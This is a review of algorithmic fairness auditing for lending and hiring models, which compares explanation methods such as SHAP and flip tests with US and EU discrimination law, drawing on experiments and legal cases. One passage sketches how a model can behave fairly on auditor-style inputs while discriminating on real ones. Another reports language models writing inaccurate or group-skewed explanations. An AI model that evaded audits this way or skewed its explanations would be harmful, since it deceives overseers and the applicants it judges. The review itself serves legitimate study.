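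### Requiring similar explanations across groups

Explanation parity concerns how the scores are distributed rather than how they add up to a gap. In a paper included in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Carlos Mougan, Laura State and colleagues propose a version that defines equal treatment by comparing the distribution of explanations, such as Shapley scores, between groups. Model A fails this test because 80% of group 0 but only 20% of group 1 receive a positive score for postcode.

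When complete sets of Shapley scores are the explanations, this standard is stricter than demographic parity. The scores add up to the output, so two groups with identical distributions of explanations must also have identical approval rates. But groups with identical approval rates can have different explanations. If 75% of applicants had a rent record, Model B would approve both groups equally but still fail the standard, because its postcode and group scores would differ between them. The name "equal treatment" may mislead a lawyer, because Model A fails this standard even though it satisfies equal treatment in the formal sense by giving neighbours with the same rent record the same answer.

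Popoola and Sheppard propose a narrower condition that compares only people who are alike in the features relevant to the decision. They call it conditional invariance. In slightly different notation, it is:

$$P\bigl(E(X)\in S\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\;G=0\bigr)=P\bigl(E(X)\in S\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\;G=1\bigr)$$

E(X) is the explanation of a person's result, G is her group, and X_rel stands for her relevant features. The equation must hold for every set of explanations S and every combination of relevant features x. People with the same relevant features should therefore receive the same mix of explanations, whatever their group.

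Popoola and Sheppard define the relevant features as all features except the protected attribute and its proxies. An auditor therefore has to decide whether postcode is a proxy before applying the test, and that decision determines whether Model A passes.

| Relevant features | Explanation method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode and rent record | Interventional SHAP | Passes | Fails |
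| Postcode and rent record | Conditional SHAP | Fails | Fails |
| Rent record only | Either | Fails | Fails |

In the second row, Model A fails only because conditional SHAP gives opposite group scores to refused neighbours from different groups, not because Model A treats them differently.

### Limits on proving that explanations are fair

Popoola and Sheppard argue that an auditor cannot establish conditional invariance from observational data without causal assumptions. As with counterfactual fairness, the obstacle is that nobody observes the same person in both groups. The auditor must construct a counterfactual copy, assume that matched applicants are comparable, or know how group membership affects the other features.

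This is convincing if the aim is to show that group membership caused a difference in explanations. But the equation has a weaker requirement, because it compares different people who share the same relevant features. An auditor with enough data can count their explanations, as in the table above. The auditor still needs causal assumptions to decide which features are proxies and to interpret any difference as an effect of group membership.

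A separate problem arises when the auditor can only submit cases to a model and observe its outputs. The problem remains even if everyone agrees on the causes. Popoola and Sheppard sketch a proof along these lines:

1. A lender uses an unfair model for real applicants.
2. It builds a second model that copies the unfair one on realistic cases but behaves like a fair model on the cases an auditor is likely to submit.
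3. The explanation method depends only on the outputs for the submitted cases, so it produces the same explanations as it would for a fair model.
4. The auditor therefore cannot distinguish the lender's model from a fair one.

SHAP is vulnerable to this kind of deception because interventional scores often require unrealistic combinations of features, which a model can learn to recognise. For auditors who rely on outputs alone, the proof supports Popoola and Sheppard's view that such explanations cannot certify a fair process. It does not apply to an auditor who can read Model A's code and see that it uses only the postcode.

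### Which legal test comes closest

If postcode counts as relevant, conditional invariance resembles the test for direct discrimination, since both compare people from different groups in similar situations. But the legal test concerns how a lender treated them, and a difference in explanations may not amount to worse treatment. In Popoola and Sheppard's illustration, two applicants who differ only in their group both get loans, although the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. That applicant would have a stronger claim if this raised her interest rate, or if a slightly larger debt would have led the lender to refuse her but not the other applicant.

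If postcode counts as a proxy, the condition also catches some neutral rules with unequal effects, as indirect discrimination law does. Unlike that law, it gives the lender no chance to justify the rule. Model A would fail even if postcode were an excellent and necessary predictor of repayment. No legal test discussed here matches conditional invariance exactly, and a failed test is best treated as a reason to investigate.

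### When the explanation is unfair but the decision is not

Model A's lender could send every refused applicant the same accurate letter naming her postcode, and its 60-point gap would remain. A lender could also make lawful decisions but explain them less well to one group. Popoola and Sheppard note that SHAP and LIME may approximate a model less accurately for minorities who are rare in the data, even when the model is unbiased.

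Language models can introduce further differences when they turn attribution scores into letters. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied this step separately in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They trained models without protected attributes on four datasets, which covered German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and American law students. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction and calculated their SHAP scores. Five language models then explained each prediction, using the person's details and the three features that most influenced the prediction.

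To find the source of any disparity, the researchers gave the language models the person's true protected attributes, withheld them, or changed one of them. They measured whether each explanation was accurate, which features it mentioned and how positive its wording was. All five models produced significant disparities between groups or between versions of the prompt.

The explanations differed in accuracy mainly because of people's other features. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience was always an advantage, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this level of experience. As a result, its explanations gave the correct direction of the most important feature's effect for 37% of women and 70% of men. The two most accurate language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no disparities in accuracy.

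Differences in content and tone came mostly from the protected attribute itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a disclaimer that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision in 38% of its explanations for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell from 38% to 10%. These disclaimers took up space in explanations limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' explanations covered an average of 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it did not. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than girls, but only when the prompt included their sex.

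Withholding protected attributes removed most of the differences in content and tone but not the differences in accuracy. It sometimes introduced new errors. For example, GPT-4o mini produced more made-up feature values for women and younger employees. With the attributes withheld, only the two most accurate models showed no significant disparity between groups. Small differences could still exist, since each dataset supplied only 100 people and the researchers used one English prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate overall at describing the direction of a feature's influence but still produced half of the disparities in content, so these disparities may persist even if newer language models make fewer factual errors.

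Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend auditing the written explanations separately from the decisions. They note that Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not address differences in explanations between groups. Other laws may do so. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", so a lender that deliberately sent less informative refusal letters to one ethnic group could face a claim even if every refusal was lawful. A letter that cited a favourable feature as a reason for refusal would also conflict with the lender's duty to give its actual reasons, whatever the applicant's group.

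## How people judge fairness from explanations

An audit often ends with someone reading an explanation and deciding whether the system looks fair. An auditor, a loan officer or a refused applicant may each judge by a different idea of fairness, and that idea may match neither the law's nor the explanation method's.

### Perceived fairness and appropriate judgements

Perceived fairness is a person's opinion of how fair a system is, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Fairness under a stated standard, such as demographic parity, is a property of the system that anyone can check. Deck and colleagues question why higher perceived fairness should be a goal in itself. They suggest aiming for appropriate perceptions, which are favourable if and only if the system is fair.

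Applying that definition requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose someone reads that Model A uses only postcodes and calls it fair. That judgement is appropriate under fairness through unawareness, but not under demographic parity.

Opinions also change for reasons unrelated to any fairness standard. Deck and colleagues cite a study in which people's ratings depended mainly on whether the decision favoured them. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, an experiment on loan approval with 267 people, explanations improved participants' ratings of how fairly the lender had informed them. Those ratings are weak evidence of whether the lender's decisions were fair. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, notes that fairness studies relied mainly on such ratings, and only a few measured whether people followed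 unfair recommendations.

### The "Trust Junk" experiment

"Trust junk" is explanatory material that increases trust without being meaningfully connected to the model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether such material, even if all its facts were correct, could win support for an openly discriminatory model.

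The study used records of 20,000 candidates who took the US bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, between 1991 and 1997. Its model ignored grades and class rank, and predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most of these candidates passed, the model was still right 93.7% of the time, though predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

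The 83 participants, members of the public on an online research platform, each reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. The researchers randomly assigned them to see different amounts of material:

- The baseline group (28 people) saw basic information about the model's origin, the candidate's profile and the model's prediction.
- The second group (27 people) also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
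- The third group (28 people) saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores on each feature and short profiles of three similar candidates.

The researchers chose this material to mislead. The basic information named a prestigious university as the model's developer, and the accuracy figure appeared without the 94.8% for comparison. The charts covered every feature in the data, which implied that the model used them all. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail. The researchers left out feature importance scores, which would have shown that the model relied on race and gender.

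Participants who saw all the material agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. The reported statistics imply that the amount of material explains roughly 14% of the variation in agreement. Participants who saw all of it also followed the model more often when it was wrong (89.3% of errors, against 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group.

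The effect on perceived fairness was less clear. On a seven-point scale, the baseline group rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9, and the other two groups each rated it at 4.8. The p-value for race was 0.035, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four questions. Ratings on the other three questions, which covered gender bias, overall bias and ethics, did not differ significantly. In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group raised problems with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what drove the predictions, and none identified it fully.

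The experiment is therefore better evidence about trust and agreement than about perceived fairness. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of support for discrimination, because it includes cases where the model predicted that a strong candidate would pass. Each group saw everything the previous group saw and more, so the results do not show which items persuaded people. No group saw a useful explanation, so the experiment does not test SHAP or flip tests. It is most relevant to audits where the company under review decides what goes in the file.

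### Different explanations for the same recommendations

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) varied the content of explanations instead of the amount. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide, with an AI recommendation, whether each one described a professor or a teacher.

One group saw no explanations. For the other two, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced each recommendation. One of these groups saw results from a model that used job-related words such as "research", and the other saw results from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "husband". Both models gave the same recommendations, including six errors that matched gender stereotypes. They labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

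Participants rated the model with job-related words 3.53 out of 5 for fairness and the model with gendered words 2.54. They were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the second model, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from Texas McCombs, the business school where De-Arteaga works. People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%.

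These extra overrides did not make the decisions more accurate. Accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three groups, with no significant difference. Neither type of explanation helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

The explanations changed who was affected by the errors. Without them, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of men professors. Gendered explanations cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, because participants made fewer of these errors about women and more about men. Job-related explanations widened the gap. An auditor who compared only error rates between men and women would see an improvement among participants shown gendered explanations, although they were no better at the task.

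### Gender and its proxy in loan decisions

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues studied a case closer to Models A and B in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They had 350 people judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, in two rounds of ten applicants each. The applications came from Prosper, an online lending platform, but the researchers added an invented gender or university to each. One model used gender directly, and the other used university, which was a proxy for gender because some applicants had attended women's colleges. In each round, the AI predicted on-time repayment for 60% of men and 40% of women.

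Some participants saw how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Between rounds, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. They also told some participants in the university groups which colleges were associated with women. The table gives the statistically significant changes. The parity ratio is the share of women whom participants expected to repay on time, divided by the same share for men.

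| Change | Feature shown | Fairness rating (five-point scale) | Parity ratio | Favourable decisions for women |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adding explanations | Gender | −0.89 | −0.13 | −13 points |
| Adding explanations | University | Not significant | −0.10 | −7 points |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | Gender | Not significant | Not significant | +8 points |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | University | −0.43 | +0.10 | +7 points |
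| Disclosing the bias and the proxy, with explanations | University | −0.66 | +0.16 | +10 points |

In a study by Goyal and colleagues, explanations helped people notice a model's bias when the model used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases, the explanations made people's decisions less equal. The researchers suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction. Some participants who saw that attending a women's college counted against an applicant concluded that it was not a good college.

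Explanations also raised accuracy, by about four percentage points for gender and two for university. But the researchers had built the gender gap into the repayment outcomes they used to measure accuracy, so participants could score better by following the biased model. This is the weakness of bias-preserving metrics described earlier.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. According to Goyal and colleagues, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) studied bidding in rental housing markets and found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after they stopped receiving the model's advice.

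### Reacting to a sensitive feature or to a disparity

In both experiments, people responded to the features they could see. Schoeffer and colleagues gave both explanation groups the same recommendations, with the same gender disparity, yet the fairness ratings differed by a point. In Goyal and colleagues' first round, the AI's approval gap was the same in every group, but only explanations that listed gender lowered the ratings. Participants saw applicants one at a time, which made the gap hard to notice.

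That does not make the ratings mistaken, because Schoeffer and colleagues asked about the AI's procedures, including whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words. Anyone who believes in fairness through unawareness should give the gendered model a lower rating. The ratings would mislead an auditor who treated them as evidence about outcomes.

People may also change their minds when they learn more. Schoeffer and colleagues cite studies in which participants viewed the use of sensitive features differently after learning that removing them could harm marginalised groups, or that including them made error rates more equal.

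A sensitive feature can appear in an explanation even when the model did not use it. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' study of written explanations, three language models gave students' health as a reason for their predicted results, although they had been told in the prompt that the predictive model had not used it. A reader who objected to the use of health would be blaming the predictive model for a reason the language models had added.

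### When explanations help people notice bias

Explanations are most useful when the model relies on the protected attribute itself and the explanation names it. Goyal and colleagues' gender group noticed the bias under these conditions. The hate-speech annotators also did best with a good occlusion explanation, which highlighted the group words.

When a model uses a proxy, people also need to know about the disparity, and it helps to know how the proxy relates to the protected group. The largest improvement in Goyal and colleagues' study came from disclosing both alongside explanations. But every participant received some disclosure before the second round, so practice may account for part of the change. People with both explanations and disclosures made decisions no more equal than people with neither, so the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations.

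Comparing similar cases may also help. Dodge and colleagues (2019), cited by Goyal and colleagues, found that these comparisons made differences in fairness between cases easier to notice. Their value depends on which outcomes the reader sees. Correll and colleagues concealed the model's discrimination by showing similar candidates' real exam results.

An explanation can also show a disparity between groups directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart. The chart showed the AI's supposed bias between ethnic groups and how much each feature contributed to it. Participants' accuracy differed between Black and white candidates by an average of 26.6 percentage points when participants worked alone, 16.7 with recommendations,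 and 11.1 with recommendations and the chart.

Much or all of that improvement may come from the unequal number of decisions in each condition. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and chance differences between groups shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone who was right 60% of the time for both groups would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance alone. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the different numbers insignificant, but these chance gaps are close to the gaps they found. They also generated the recommendations and charts artificially, and the chart did not significantly reduce how often people followed the AI. A better test would use the same number of decisions in each condition.

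Neither of these 2026 experiments replicates the earlier ones. Correll and colleagues adapted their fairness questions from Goyal and colleagues but tested a different kind of material, and Daish and colleagues tested a new kind of chart. The finding that explanations expose direct bias but not proxy bias still rests mainly on one study, which used lay participants and partly invented data.

### Rules that rely on human review

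Colorado's new law and the EU AI Act both give human reviewers a role in checking AI decisions. Deck and colleagues warn of "humans-in-the-loophole", reviewers who merely legitimise whatever the model recommends. They also cite an experiment suggesting that system providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal unfairness.

Human review can still reduce a disparity. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruitment with and without AI, using a gender-fairness score on which higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. When recruiters chose among those recommendations, the score was 0.791, but it was 0.813 when recruiters searched by hand. These results support the use of human judgement in recruitment, but they don't show that explanations make decisions fairer.

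When Model A refuses an applicant, both the file and the letter to her would mention her postcode but not reveal the outcome gap. Model B's explanations would mention group membership. A reviewer who objected to its use might refuse the applicants Model B favours, and the final decisions would then match Model A's.

Reviewers therefore need approval rates by group, information about likely proxies, and the explanation of each case, along with instructions on how to use this information. Goyal and colleagues' participants responded to the disclosures by making more favourable decisions about women. A loan officer who applied a lower standard to women for that reason could expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment in the US or direct discrimination in the EU. It would be safer to report the suspect rule to someone who can change it for every applicant.

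A regulator can test whether review works by giving reviewers cases with known errors and counting how many they correct, how many new errors they introduce, and which groups are affected. Asking reviewers whether the system seems fair would not show this, because distrusting the model did not help participants in Schoeffer and colleagues' study find its mistakes.

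## How a mismatch changes an audit's finding and remedy

An auditor who misreads an explanation may leave a bad rule in place for every applicant, whereas a loan officer who does so gets one case wrong. An audit starts with a legal question, then proceeds to a measurement, a finding and, if necessary, a remedy. For Model A, the legal question might be whether the postcode rule puts group 1 at a disadvantage that the lender cannot justify. If the auditor instead measures the model's use of the group field, the finding and remedy will be based on the answer to a different question.

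### False clearances, false alarms and wrong remedies

A mismatch between method and law can cause three errors:

- False clearance: the auditor passes a system that breaks the applicable law, or that the firm would at least have to justify.
- False alarm: the auditor reports a breach that the applicable law does not recognise.
- Wrong remedy: the firm changes the system in a way that leaves the legal problem in place or creates a new one.

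A false clearance can last for years. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from home, and checks whether they do. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple algorithm to help choose whom to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, took vocational courses or lived near their parents. It did not use migration background, so DUO at first said that origin played no role, according to *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused* in the Dutch university magazine Cursor. But students with a migration background tended to live closer to their parents, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. The unequal treatment went unnoticed for more than ten years and affected more than 350,000 students.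 In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination.

DUO first appealed to fairness through unawareness, and a SHAP score of zero for migration background would have seemed to support this defence. Journalists found the disparity by looking at who was under investigation, and national statistics later confirmed it. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) adds that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when the risk of fraud was low. The risk category alone cannot explain that difference, so an auditor relying on an explanation of the algorithm might have missed part of the problem even after recognising distance as a proxy.

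Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, describe a case that could lead to a false alarm, in which a lender refuses an applicant for having an Android phone instead of an iPhone. Many people would call that unfair, but UK law does not protect people on grounds of income or spending habits. An auditor could criticise the rule as arbitrary, but it would be unlawful discrimination only if it also disadvantaged a protected group without justification.

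In the lending example, a mismatch can lead to the wrong remedy. An auditor who wants equal approval rates might tell Model A's lender to favour group 1 within Z=1. That change would produce Model B, which openly treats people differently by group. Another auditor, relying on attribution scores, would object to Model B's use of the group field. The lender could stop using the field by refusing the 480 applicants who benefit from it, but that would bring back Model A.

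A better remedy might be to approve everyone with a rent-payment record, whatever their postcode. That rule would approve 60% of each group without using group membership, so the adverse impact ratio would be 1. Compared with Model A, it would refuse 400 more applicants in Z=0 and approve 600 more in Z=1. The lender could reasonably adopt it only if rent records predict repayment well enough, and attribution scores and approval ratios don't measure that.

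The next table compares earlier results with two legal questions. "Treatment" covers direct discrimination and disparate treatment, and "effects" covers indirect discrimination and disparate impact.

| Method | Model A | Model B | If the legal question is treatment | If the legal question is effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP, average score for group | 0 | 0.15 | Detects B's use of group, but misses any unlawful reason for A's postcode rule | False clearance for A |
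| Conditional SHAP, average score for group | 0.15 | 0.06 | Possible false alarm for A; understates B's use of group | Ranks A as worse, but does not measure the gap |
| Flip test, decisions that change | 0 of 2,000 | 600 of 2,000 | Identifies the people B treats differently, but misses any unlawful reason for A's postcode rule | False clearance for A |
| Gap decomposition, in percentage points | Postcode +60 | Postcode +42, group −30 | May make B's use of group look harmless | Traces the gap to postcode, but cannot justify it |
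| Adverse impact ratio | 0.25 | 0.85 | Possible false alarm for A; false clearance for B if the auditor applies the four-fifths rule | Supports the first step of a claim against A |

### The same report under different laws

Suppose an auditor reports that Model A never uses group membership, and that it approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. If the loans are US mortgages, the lender can face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The approval rates then matter more than the finding about group membership, because they support the first step of such a claim. A summary that led with the group membership finding would mislead the board about the lender's main legal risk.

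If the same lender uses Model A for car loans, the federal credit statute applies. Since July 2026, its regulator has read the statute as covering only intentional discrimination. Under that reading, the fact that Model A does not use group membership in its decisions is relevant evidence, because it rules out the most obvious form of disparate treatment. The lender could still have chosen the postcode as an intentional proxy for group membership, so the auditor would have to find out why the lender chose it.

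The change also reverses which model looks riskier. Under an effects test, Model A's ratio of 0.25 is much more concerning than Model B's 0.85. If only intentional treatment counts, Model B is riskier because its lender wrote group membership into the rule.

Black and colleagues point out that the 2026 rule does not settle whether the credit statute itself prohibits disparate impact, so a lender should still be careful about dropping its outcome tests. In the EU, a single case can raise questions of both direct and indirect discrimination about the same model, so an auditor needs to report on both treatment and effects.

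### What an explanation can prove in a discrimination case

A claimant can use an explanation to help establish a prima facie case, as a Finnish credit dispute shows. In July 2015, Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who wanted to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he had no record of payment defaults and that the company had not checked his income. The scoring system awarded points according to how common poor credit records were among people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

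Finland's equality tribunal cited this comparison when it ruled against the company in March 2018. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* records that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and set a conditional fine of €100,000. The comparison was in effect a flip test, applied separately to sex and language, but the applicant could not have run it himself. The company at first told him its decision needed no justification, and the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year before taking the case to the tribunal.

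*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that a counterfactual explanation can give someone grounds to demand that a decision be revoked, whereas group statistics measure whether a model distributes benefits or harms unjustly overall. The paper also warns that a decision can have more than one counterfactual explanation. Under Model B, a group-0 applicant in Z=1 with a rent record would have got the loan if she had been in group 1, but also if she had lived in the other postcode. Only the first explanation is evidence of direct discrimination, so her lawyer needs to ask about group membership specifically.

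A claimant alleging indirect discrimination may not need an explanation of the model. Egypt Independent reports that the campaign group Global Witness ran experiments in which Facebook showed job advertisements for mechanics mainly to men and those for preschool teachers mainly to women. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025). The ruling is not binding, but a court that heard the case would have to consider it, according to KVIA, a Texas television station.

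Nor does UK law, which resembles EU law here, require claimants to prove why a rule disadvantages their group, as Sargeant and Magnusson explain.

Explanations are much weaker as rebuttal evidence. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examine whether explanations produced after training can establish the elements of discrimination under EU law. They consider these methods useful in many cases, but not reliable enough to serve as the only guarantee of fair outcomes. El-Sharif's summary of the article (2022) gives several reasons:

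1. The methods often approximate the model, so an explanation may be inaccurate.
2. LIME relies on random sampling and may explain the same case differently each time.
3. Some methods wrongly assume that features are independent.
4. The methods are not designed to show whether groups have equal outcomes.
5. They therefore cannot reliably demonstrate the absence of discrimination.

The problem of outcomes matters most here. An auditor can calculate Model A's score of zero exactly and get the same answer every time, but the score would not rebut a claim of indirect discrimination, which concerns neutral rules. El-Sharif overstates the point by calling outcome parity essential to EU law, because the law lets a lender justify unequal outcomes.

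In a direct discrimination case, a zero score for the recorded attribute rebuts the allegation that the model used that attribute, but not an allegation that it used proxies.

An explanation can identify what the lender has to justify, such as Model A's use of postcode, but it does not provide the justification. Even good evidence that a feature improves predictions usually does not defeat a claim of direct discrimination. Until 2012, European insurers could charge men and women different premiums if statistics supported the difference. Sargeant and Magnusson recount how the European Court of Justice ended that practice. A lender that showed how much sex improved its model's accuracy might therefore strengthen a discrimination claim against it.

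Lawyers also have to make the evidence understandable. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, note that lawyers may be unable to audit a system or interpret raw audit data. They cite research suggesting that judges do not find conventional counterfactual explanations intuitive. An expert witness might do better to present a flip test as a comparison with a hypothetical applicant, a kind of comparison that discrimination lawyers already use.

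### How US lenders test their models

Interviews published by Black and colleagues in June 2026 show that when bank staff review a model's inputs, they ask whether each variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, then test whether it correlates strongly with a protected characteristic. This procedure combines unawareness with a search for close proxies.

To test for disparate impact, lenders compare approval rates or average scores, mostly by race and sex, although the law covers other groups. One lawyer said their bank instead compares the model's predictions with each group's historical default rate and treats the model as low-risk if it does not make the existing difference worse. That standard is bias-preserving, much like equalised odds, and could wrongly clear a model under a law that requires the bank to justify the difference.

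Many lenders that find a disparity search for a less discriminatory model. Most participants described "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Several participants thought drop-one analysis was inadequate for complex models, and the FinRegLab study's poor results from dropping features support this view.

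Banks often keep the weaker method because they fear disparate treatment claims. Many do not let model developers see applicants' estimated race or sex, or even the results of the disparity tests. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. A lawyer described a partial solution, an automatic tool that lets developers estimate bias without seeing the demographic data. The bank limits how often developers may use it, to keep them from working out the data through repeated tests.

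Business managers usually make the final decision, and some accept almost no loss of predictive performance. One vendor found this inconsistent because banks may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it, yet reject a similar loss when it comes from reducing a disparity. Other participants described fair-lending work as a search for documents that would satisfy the regulator. A typical justification memo lists the model's variables, its test results and any fairer alternatives, with the bank's reasons for adopting or rejecting them.

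Participants said regulators' examinations motivated this work more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer said the bank would not even review its models "if it wasn't for the fair lending legal risk." This suggests a change in what examiners look for could reduce outcome testing even where applicants can still sue. But Black and colleagues did not interview staff at smaller institutions or state regulators, and participants may have presented their employers favourably.

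An applicant who has to propose a fairer model usually has neither the lender's data nor the means to train thousands of alternatives. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes a "resource-information asymmetry" that can stop claimants from gathering enough evidence.

### Matching the method to the legal standard

An auditor can avoid many mismatches by making the legal choices before running any software. Deck and colleagues likewise place the choice of fairness objectives at the start of an AI system's development, when its designers define the problem. For an audit, the order could be:

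1. Name the legal question. "Is the model biased?" is too vague, because it could refer to the use of group membership, a proxy or unequal effects.
2. Choose the comparator and explain the choice. Comparing Model A's applicants only within Z=1 hides the effect of the postcode rule.
3. List the admissible features, meaning those the lender may rely on, and say who decided this and on what evidence. A lender cannot treat postcode as admissible merely because it improves predictions.
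4. State the causal assumptions. An auditor who wants to know what would have happened to an applicant in another group must say whether her postcode would also have changed.
5. Choose a method that measures what the legal question requires.
6. If effects matter, compare outcomes as well, whatever the explanations show.
7. State what the result cannot show.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) shows why the third step matters. Its method divides the features of a job application into protected proxies and legitimate qualifications, then changes the proxies and checks whether the decision changes. In its evaluation, the size of the attribution scores alone did not identify the decisions that had changed. The results still depend on how the features are divided, because the method will not test the influence of a proxy that the auditor lists as a legitimate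 qualification.

Auditors often lack the evidence for the fourth step. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that AI models often lack the causal information needed to prove a discrimination case. Without that information, an auditor can still count approvals or run a flip test on the group field.

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (October 2026) gives a reason for the separate outcome test. In experiments on models that classify human rights cases, measures of the explanations changed while measures of fairness did not. An auditor who looked only at the explanations would have inferred a meaningful change. The study does not show that the two always move independently, because none of its interventions changed fairness. It also identified groups from keywords, which may describe a legal concept instead of the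 people in a case.

The table applies the procedure to four questions about a lending model.

| Legal question | Comparison | Suitable evidence | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did recorded group membership change a decision? | The same application with a different group | Flip test on all applicants, and the model's code if available | Whether a proxy counts as the protected attribute; in the US, intent |
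| Did the lender choose a feature because of who has it? | Similar places or people without the feature | Emails, design documents and the history of the rule | The size of the rule's effect on the group |
| Does a neutral rule disadvantage a group without justification? | Everyone in a comparable situation to whom the lender applies the rule | Approval rates, gap decomposition, repayment data and tests of alternatives | How much disadvantage a court will accept |
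| What were the main reasons for a refusal? | A reference group that the regulation allows | Attribution scores that accurately describe the deployed model | Whether the model treats groups fairly |

An audit may need several of these rows. In every case, the auditor should not rely only on explanations from the company under audit, because companies can produce misleading explanations.

### Bias that a system produces and inequality that it reflects

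Even if an auditor has matched the method to the law, the finding may not show who should act on it. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes dividing bias by its source, using categories from the mathematician Paola Lopez. Socio-technical bias arises when social inequality makes the data misrepresent what they are supposed to measure. Societal bias arises when the data accurately describe an unjust society.

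Fahimi and colleagues connect each category of bias with an idea from the philosopher Nancy Fraser's theory of justice. They link socio-technical bias with recognition, which here means acknowledging that a system has wrongly used someone's identity. The developer can correct the system, and the person affected may have a legal claim. They link societal bias with redistribution, because changing the model would not correct the unequal distribution of money, property or opportunities behind the bias.

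Fahimi and colleagues' hiring example is a fictional rejection letter based on Amazon's recruitment algorithm. It gives the applicant three reasons: she has less than three years' experience in technology, attended an all-female college and cannot code in Java. The reference to her college reveals a proxy for sex. They classify this as socio-technical bias and suggest adding synthetic CVs to balance the training data. They also think the letter could support a prima facie case of discrimination, since the employer holds most of the other evidence.

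In Fahimi and colleagues' credit example, a bank refuses a woman a loan and lists her lack of a real estate loan among its reasons. That reason is linked to sex because women have historically owned less property. The refusal letter doesn't mention the link, so she would need outside knowledge to notice it. Fahimi and colleagues regard property as a legitimate indicator of financial reliability, so they classify the problem as societal bias that calls for political change.

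The distinction helps the auditor choose a remedy. If landlords refuse to rent to group 1 outside Z=1, retraining Model A will not change the landlords' behaviour. If the lender's old records describe prejudiced refusals instead of actual defaults, the lender needs better records. But Model A's attribution scores would be the same in both cases, so the auditor has to investigate how the lender collected its data.

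The proposed remedy for the hiring model also needs more than equal numbers of men and women in the training data. If the added CVs from women are labelled with the same unfair rejections as the old ones, the model can learn the same preference for men from a balanced dataset.

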